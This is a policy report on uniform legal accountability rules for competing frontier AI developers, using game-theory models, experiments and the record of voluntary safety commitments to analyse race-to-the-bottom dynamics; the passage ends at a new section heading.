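# Uniform accountability rules for competing AI developers

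## What uniform accountability rules are

Uniform accountability rules are legal duties that apply equally to every company building the most capable AI models, with a way to check compliance and penalties for violations. These companies are called frontier developers, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They compete for customers, investment and technical leads, and safety work takes time and money. Supporters of uniform rules believe that binding every developer would keep this competition from weakening safety. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that partly establish such rules, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill in July 2026.

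Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready on March 1, and the models are about equally capable. A's safety team wants another month to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If A waits and B does not, B has a month to sign up customers who might have chosen either. If A releases its model immediately, it does so without those tests. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores describes a similar case over several rounds. One company tests for six months and its rival for three. The company that tested longer loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months the next time, then two, then one. Bores sponsored New York's frontier AI law, so he writes as an advocate.

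Now suppose a law requires both companies to run the extra month of tests. Both ship on the first of April, so B loses the head start that gave A a reason to hurry. This report examines the claim that a rule that delays every rival equally removes the advantage of skipping the tests. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes an early version of this argument. It calls for enforceable standards that apply to everyone and warns that otherwise some firms will cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences.

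The rule removes only the loss that comes from falling behind a rival, and both companies still lose a month of sales. The same delay is harder on a company that is running out of money than on one with cash in the bank. The rule works only if it covers B, someone notices if B skips the tests, and the penalty outweighs the benefit of a month's head start. Companies would also still race to be ready first, because a fixed month of testing doesn't change their order. If A had finished training in February, it would have shipped in March, ahead of B.

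Competition does not settle every decision, and companies do sometimes wait alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on later ones, while Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, as reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This difference gives the claim slight support, since Anthropic appears willing to wait longer if every company must. But this is one company's plan, and a first trial might well be short for other reasons.

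### Duty, evidence, checker, consequence

An accountability rule has four parts: a binding duty, evidence that the company met it, someone who checks the evidence, and a consequence for failure. New York's data-security law, which Bores presents as a model for AI, has all four. Businesses that handle consumers' data must maintain reasonable security. They document their security programmes and report breaches to the state attorney general, who can sue those that don't comply.

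If any one part is missing, B can skip the month of biological testing. If the law requires the testing but nobody checks the results, B can run a token test in an afternoon. If an inspector checks but has no power to act, B can ship anyway and accept the bad press. Voluntary commitments lack the binding duty, and usually the consequence too. Brookings adds that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link. InfoCom reports a similar argument from Amodei, that one company going back on its commitments is enough to endanger the public. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development demands more than voluntary commitments.

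Debates about AI law often run together four kinds of measure that would treat B quite differently:

- Disclosure obliges B to publish what it tested and found, or to tell the government, and leaves it to the readers to object.
- An audit sends an outsider into B to check.
- Approval keeps B's model off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence, as happens with new medicines and aircraft.
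- Liability comes after the harm, when a court makes B pay the people it injured.

Much disclosure takes the form of a safety framework or a system card. A safety framework is a developer's written account of the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Audits also differ in what they examine. A compliance audit checks whether B did what it promised in its framework, and an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If B promised little in its framework and kept those promises, it could pass the compliance audit but fail the adequacy assessment.

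Rules can require government testing without requiring government approval. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, evaluate the strongest models before release, with the final decision left to the developer. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) includes options under which an agency, or a court at the agency's request, could block a model. Both companies would keep liability in addition to other legal requirements, so a developer that complied with those requirements could still be sued.

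### Research, release and deployment

A rule must also specify which stage of a model's life it applies to. The research stage covers training, testing and use of the model inside the company before outsiders have access. This is broader than the everyday meaning of research, since it includes using a finished model to write the company's own software, which developers often call "internal deployment". Release is the decision to give outsiders access to the model or to publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer cannot take back published weights, because anyone who has them can run a copy. Deployment is the period after release, when people are using the model and a developer that has not shared the weights can still monitor, repair or withdraw it.

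A runs its month of tests at the end of the research stage, so a rule about release easily covers them. But such a rule does not cover how B uses its model during testing. If B may use the model to develop its successor while the tests run, B loses a month of sales but still pulls ahead of a rival that holds back. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to close this gap. OpenAI also expects AI-accelerated development, known as recursive self-improvement, to increase the competitive pressure on developers.

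A developer can also release a model in steps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026. A law that refers to release has to specify which step counts. Otherwise, a developer can serve its best customers before the law's requirements apply by calling that step a trial.

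### What "uniform" can mean

A law can give all developers the same duties, hold them to the same standard, or enforce its rules against them in the same way. It can do one of these without the others.

Suppose a law requires both A and B to write a safety framework and follow it. If A's framework promises two months of biological testing and B's promises two weeks, B can lawfully ship first. For the delay to be equal, both must meet the same standard. Before the governor signed New York's act, Bores described it as requiring developers to write a safety plan and follow it, on the grounds that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do. That reason is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his story of the two companies, because a developer that has lost market share can write itself a weaker plan. The version he described also barred the release of models that a developer's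 own tests found unreasonably dangerous, but that helps only to the extent that the tests are good.

Anthropic explicitly asks that a regulator review developers consistently, "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". The company lists this among the safeguards against an overreaching agency, where the concern is enforcement. A common standard does little for a developer if the regulator pursues that developer and spares its competitors. The concern is plausible, since a US government action, whatever its merits, fell on one developer in June 2026. According to CSIS, an export-control directive cut off non-US citizens from two models, both Anthropic's. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) adds that Washington forced the company that month to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

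Rules with tiers can still be uniform. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, promise both uniform national standards and requirements that vary with a developer's size. These are compatible as long as developers whose models pose similar risks are in the same tier. A small company with a weak model can have light duties, or none, without giving anyone a reason to cut corners at the frontier. Problems start when the tiers depend on something other than risk. If B earned little, and the law exempted low earners however dangerous their models, B would regain its head start.

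In American politics, "uniform" often has another meaning, one national rulebook in place of differing state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, telling a panel on December 1 that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". The legal tool for this is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Whether there is one national rulebook is a separate issue from whether rivals face equal burdens. A dozen conflicting state laws raise costs for A and B, but they can still fall evenly on both if both sell in every state.

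### The main instruments

The laws, orders and proposals that come up most often stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | EU law | In force, duties phased in |
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | July 2025 | Code under the AI Act that companies may sign | In use |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | State law | Signed |
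| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | State law | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | State legislation | Approved by mid-2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | Presidential order | Issued; voluntary for developers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | June 2, 2026 | Company proposal | Not law |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | June 10, 2026 | Company proposal | Not law; basis of its draft bill |
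| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | Bill in the US House | Not passed; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Reported October 16, 2026 | Private draft sent to lawmakers | Company has promised a partial rewrite |

The dates of the AI Act and of the California and New York signatures come from a CSIS analysis that runs through June 2026 and describes the Illinois bill as recently approved. In July, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, named Illinois as the latest of the three states to advance such legislation in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The starting date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

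Accounts of the White House order differ by a day. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says OpenAI's June 2 blueprint came out the day after the order, which would date the order June 1. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated June 2 and was published on June 5. OpenAI's blueprint is also dated June 2, but the company's announcement of it, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 3. Anthropic's framework gives only the month, so this report takes the day from Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

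The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, released an outline of a rewritten version on November 19 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and any version will have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

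Anthropic's draft bill is easy to confuse with the company's other texts. Politico revealed the draft on October 16, and CNA reports that a spokesperson told Reuters it represents the proposals in the June framework. By October 20, the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the wording on preemption, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Amodei's essay of November 30 is a separate outline of principles for legislation. On December 2, Keith still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

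## How competition can lead developers to take less care

The choice A and B face over the month of biological tests has the same structure as a standard problem in game theory, and numbers make it easier to see what a rule has to do. Suppose each company either runs the tests or skips them. The numbers below show how well each company does commercially.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
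| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping. B is in the same position, so they end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or badly informed. Even a firm promise from B to run the tests doesn't help, because A would still get more by skipping.

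Suppose a regulator has probability p of catching a company that skips the tests, and fines it F when it does. Skipping then costs an average of pF in fines. If its rival tests, A can expect 4 − pF from skipping and 3 from testing. If its rival skips, A can expect 2 − pF from skipping and 1 from testing. The gain from skipping is 1 − pF in both cases, so A does better by testing once pF exceeds 1. A regulator that catches half of all violators needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth of them needs a fine above 10. A fine that large is more than twice the best possible result of 4, and the company may not have the money to pay it.

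If the rule applies to both companies, both test and get 3, and neither pays a fine. Each is better off than without the rule, so a company can sincerely ask for a law that restricts it.

If a rule instead binds only A, then A tests and B skips testing. A gets 1, less than the 2 it had with no rule, while B gets 4. One developer is now careful where neither was before, but A has good reason to lobby against the rule or move out of its reach. If customers choose the developer that releases first, most of them end up using B's untested model.

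The table describes a single release, but companies release models repeatedly. Suppose A tests its models until the first time B skips testing, then never tests again. By skipping, B gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. B loses more than it gains if it expects more than one later round, which it will if each release has a better than even chance of leading to another on the same terms. Both companies can then keep testing without a regulator. But A has to be able to see whether B tested, and B tests in private. Both companies also have to expect more rounds on the same terms, and a company that thinks the next model will put its maker permanently ahead doesn't expect that.

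### When assurance is enough

The game changes if customers come to value tested models. Each company then gets 4 when both test, and a company that skips testing while the other tests gets only 3. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A skips** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A now does best by testing if B tests, but still does best by skipping if B skips. The two outcomes where they make the same choice are therefore stable, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to test. If A puts that probability at q, its average payoff is 1 + 3q from testing and 2 + q from skipping, so A tests when q is above one half.

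No fine is needed in this game, because A will test if it has good reason to believe that B will. B's promise is a poor reason, because B gains when A tests whether or not B does (4 instead of 1 if B tests, 3 instead of 2 if it skips), so B would promise to test in either case. Evidence checked by an outsider is much harder to fake. Verified disclosure may therefore be enough to get both developers to test, as penalties did in the first game, where disclosure alone would have achieved nothing. People who favour transparency laws and people who favour fines may both be reasoning correctly from different assumptions about the payoffs.

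*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem of this general kind. (Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.) Its suggestions include correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, sharing research and engineering problems, opening development to suitable oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to standards. The two tables show that these suggestions work in different ways. Correcting a misconception helps if the companies are in the second game but believe they are in the first. Oversight gives A evidence about B. Rewards for keeping to standards change the payoffs, and large enough rewards turn the first table into the second.

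### Models of the race

The tables treat care as a yes-or-no choice and the two companies as equally strong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both assumptions. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by dropping precautions when μ is small.

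Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, it adds the same small amount of risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

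By the same formula, if every team chooses the same safety level s, each has a one in n chance of winning, and its expected payoff rises with s. A uniform rule that held every team at s = 1 would therefore make them all better off without changing anyone's odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements but don't analyse them.

Their most surprising result concerns information. Take two fully hostile teams and μ = 2. By their formulas the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. (When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private, but ignorance is always safest.)

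This is in tension with the case for disclosure, although the model deals with information about capability and the assurance game depends on information about care. A system card usually contains both, so the model implies that a regulator might want companies to publish what they tested but disclose less about how capable their AI systems are.

Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take less care and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

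#### Where penalties help and where they hurt

Armstrong and colleagues assume that more safety is always better for the group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) leaves open whether this is true. Its players run a race of many steps for a large final prize. An unsafe player moves faster by a factor s (different from the s above), but may have a setback and lose everything it has earned. Players copy whoever is doing better, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

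In a short race, almost all of a player's payoff comes from the final prize. Payoffs here are per round, in units of the prize divided by the number of steps. Two safe players split the prize and get 0.5 each. If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 1.5 times the probability of avoiding a setback, and the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players each get 0.75 times that probability.

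| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Safe |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first game. Han and colleagues call this region the dilemma zone, and here regulation raises everyone's payoff. The bottom row is an assurance game and belongs to the compliance zone, where players settle on safety by themselves and penalties bring no further benefit. The top row belongs to the innovation zone, where two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so a regulator that forces both to be safe lowers each one's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5. The dilemma zone covers setback chances between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33 to 78 percent at this speed.

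In very long races, the model can even produce too much caution. The gains along the way then outweigh the final prize, so safe play spreads more easily, and at some levels of risk the group would do better with more risk-taking.

The model also includes a simple regulator, which catches unsafe players with some probability and takes away their earnings for that round. This barely matters in a short race. In one of the published examples, the prize is worth 100 per step while a round's benefit is 4, and neither boundary of the dilemma zone depends on the chance of getting caught. This is another form of the condition pF > 1, since losing a week's revenue won't deter a company that expects to win a market.

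The innovation zone is the best theoretical argument against blanket penalties, but it depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues report that the zones persist when a setback also hits the other racers, but they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff. That is a fair measure if a setback means a failed product. In an epidemic, however, the average leaves out the people who fall ill, so a race that looks like useful innovation to the companies can leave everyone else worse off.

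Nobody knows which zone frontier AI is in, which is a problem for a regulator that has to choose a penalty in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct and sanctioning only those that break a pledge. In the first game, A and B would both sign a pledge that takes effect only if the other signs too, since it would raise each one's payoff from 2 to 3. In the innovation zone, neither would sign, and the regulator would do no damage. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are then bound by the pledge, checked for compliance and penalised if they break it. The scheme has no way to deal with a developer that won't sign.

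### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a race much like the one Han had modelled. This let them observe behaviour that models have to assume. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

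Playing unsafe put only winners at risk of a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had played unsafe throughout had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had played unsafe half the time had half that chance.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. The researchers later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

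The results in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after the planned tests have failed. The main regression covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern is that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. In the simpler version of the regression, the odds of a participant playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had done so in the previous round. The same effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

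The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the result is significant in only one of the two versions of the full model (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In the simpler models, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

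The game's rules also made unsafe play very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and your rival always plays safe. A single unsafe round puts you half a step ahead and wins you the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, the risk of a setback from that round is only 10 percent, so playing unsafe once raises your expected payoff from 59 units for a tie to about 99. A small lead doesn't usually win a company the whole market, so the frequency of unsafe play in the game is weak evidence of how often companies would take less care.

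The experiment offers modest support for the idea that people respond to what their rivals do. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, the rival's choice shouldn't matter, because skipping precautions is always the better option. If developers behave more like these participants, showing one developer that another has been careful could change what the first one does. But the participants saw their rival's choice after every round, and no AI company sees that much of what its rivals do. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone, because every participant had a rival.

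### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence on competition and care comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and the archive scores every structure on objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures to test whether teams do worse work when they expect rivals.

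The researchers couldn't observe what each team feared, so they used facts the team could see before its project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. From these they predicted how many citations the structure would attract, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race with another team, on a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

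Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality, their work should have shown the same drop, but its quality fell less steeply. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition accounts for a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations.

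Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between structures that ended up in a race and those that didn't, which doesn't fit neatly with the main finding. They argue that a team rushes because it fears a rival, and that whether one later turns up is a poor measure of that fear. This is reasonable, but it means the main finding rests on indirect comparisons. The structural-genomics groups also tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins.

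A survey experiment fills part of this gap, because it assigned the threat of competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with preliminary results. Those who read that a rival team was very unlikely expected to spend 17 months finishing the project, while those who read that one was very likely expected to spend 11. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six kinds of care. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences gave broadly similar results. These answers are about imaginary projects, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

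In the survey, expecting a rival cut the planned time by about a third but the planned checks by very little. Similarly, an AI developer that ships early has not necessarily dropped its tests, so a rule that targets the release date might not affect how much testing is done.

Teams can rush even when the prize for coming first isn't enormous. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Losing teams get less attention, but the winner doesn't take everything, and teams still seem to have rushed.

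Mistakes in protein structures can be repaired by redoing the work. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality this way, at a cost Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer that has published a model's weights may not be able to correct its mistakes this way. The protein research also shows only that competition can reduce care. The structural-genomics groups were more careful because their employers rewarded something other than speed. No regulator had set them a standard, so we can't tell from their record whether a common rule would have worked as well.

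### Who pays when care fails

Developers don't always gain by skipping the tests, although the first game assumes they do. A bank that buys a model to handle its customers' accounts may pay more for evidence that the model won't leak their data. If that premium is worth more than 1 to the developer, it has the same effect as a penalty with pF above 1, and no regulator is needed. But customers may not reward other kinds of care in the same model. The bank gets no particular benefit from A's extra month of biological tests, because those tests mostly protect people who aren't A's customers.

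Liability can fill some of this gap. Suppose that skipping the tests creates a 5 percent chance of harm costing 100. If courts always made the company pay in full, skipping would cost it 5 on average, and it would test without any other rule. But if the company is worth only 10, it can't pay more than that, so the average cost falls to 0.5 and skipping becomes profitable again. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 would restore the incentive to test if the insurer charged less for tested models. The insurer would need to know which models developers had really tested, so someone would still have to check.

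The hardest case is one in which customers don't care about the tests and victims can't trace the harm to a company. Testing then only lowers a company's payoff. Suppose both companies get 2 if both test and 3 if both skip, while a company that skips alone still gets 4 and one that tests alone gets 1. Unlike in the first game, A and B both prefer the outcome in which neither tests, and a single developer with no rivals might well skip the tests too. Assuring each company that the other will test doesn't help here, and the expected penalty for skipping has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Both companies would vote against the rule, which they would have voted for in the first game, but it would still be worth having if it spared outsiders more than the 2 units that the companies lose between them.

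## What developers did under voluntary commitments

The games and experiments suggest that developers who fear a rival will take less care unless something holds all of them to the same standard. Frontier developers have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, so we can compare that prediction with what they did. The comparison is rough because a company that changes course usually has several reasons, such as competition, public pressure, fear of lawsuits or technical judgement, and publicises the ones it likes.

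### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. By February 2025, the UK government had added more companies to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below the framework's thresholds.

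The commitments cover companies in America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, a wider range than any one country's law is likely to cover. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Nobody is required to check whether companies keep their commitments, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of them had not provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Competition could explain the delay, since testing just before launch takes time, but so could security concerns or the lack of an agreed procedure. Access later improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5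 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt all of the frameworks. Anthropic revised the document in October 2024 and twice more in 2025, and OpenAI issued a new version of its framework in April 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. While the commitments were voluntary, developers could rewrite them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI used revisions to make some safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

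### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). This pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would be unable to continue its safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do, much as the biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed their work for fear of competitors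 who usually never appeared.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic says keeping catastrophic risk reliably low would require the stricter measures, but that it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

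An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' conduct or position triggers a further promise. The last row of this table shows the situation that is not in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
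| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

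(A "highly capable" model is, for now, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.)

In its second promise, Anthropic commits to being careful if it knows that the others are, which makes the assurance game company policy. But it needs strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive competitor is enough to release it from the promise. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Outside checks on every developer would make this promise much stronger, even without fines.

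The policy also covers cases where Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk from AI is high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, must approve the decision. These requirements are real constraints, but nobody outside the company's own governance can stop it from going ahead.

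Anthropic has been open about the influence of competition. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Technical judgement also played a part. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. These are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds, but they don't explain why the company stopped promising to pause.

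This is the clearest case in the record of competition weakening a safety promise. The main reason to doubt it is that a company may prefer to blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. One critic, in a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if the promise had always depended on other developers, Anthropic could have said so from the start. Version 3.4, which Anthropic issued in July 2026, still included the appendix.

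### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Anthropic's clause promises more when its competitors are careful. An older clause, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, allows OpenAI to require less of itself if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability.

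Before making the change, the developer must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back up that claim.

A sensible argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, refusing the same help at OpenAI inconveniences honest users and protects few people. But the clause's conditions become easier to meet as the rival becomes more dangerous. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a disastrous attack to 10 percent, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 10.2 percent. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small, but if five developers reasoned this way and each added the same amount, the chance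 would reach 11 percent. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival doesn't prevent this, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the worst company's standards.

Under another, less noticed passage in the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers consider, among other things, the risk already created by other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This is part of the ordinary decision, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. Rivals' conduct could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

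Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. The Decoder noted that the new version followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports are consistent with competition already affecting the company, but they don't prove that it produced the clause.

OpenAI and Anthropic handle their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU AI Act, for instance, and Anthropic has compliance frameworks for laws such as California's SB 53. If either company weakens its voluntary framework, its legal duties stay the same, except where the law only requires it to follow whatever it has written.

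### The pauses of 2026

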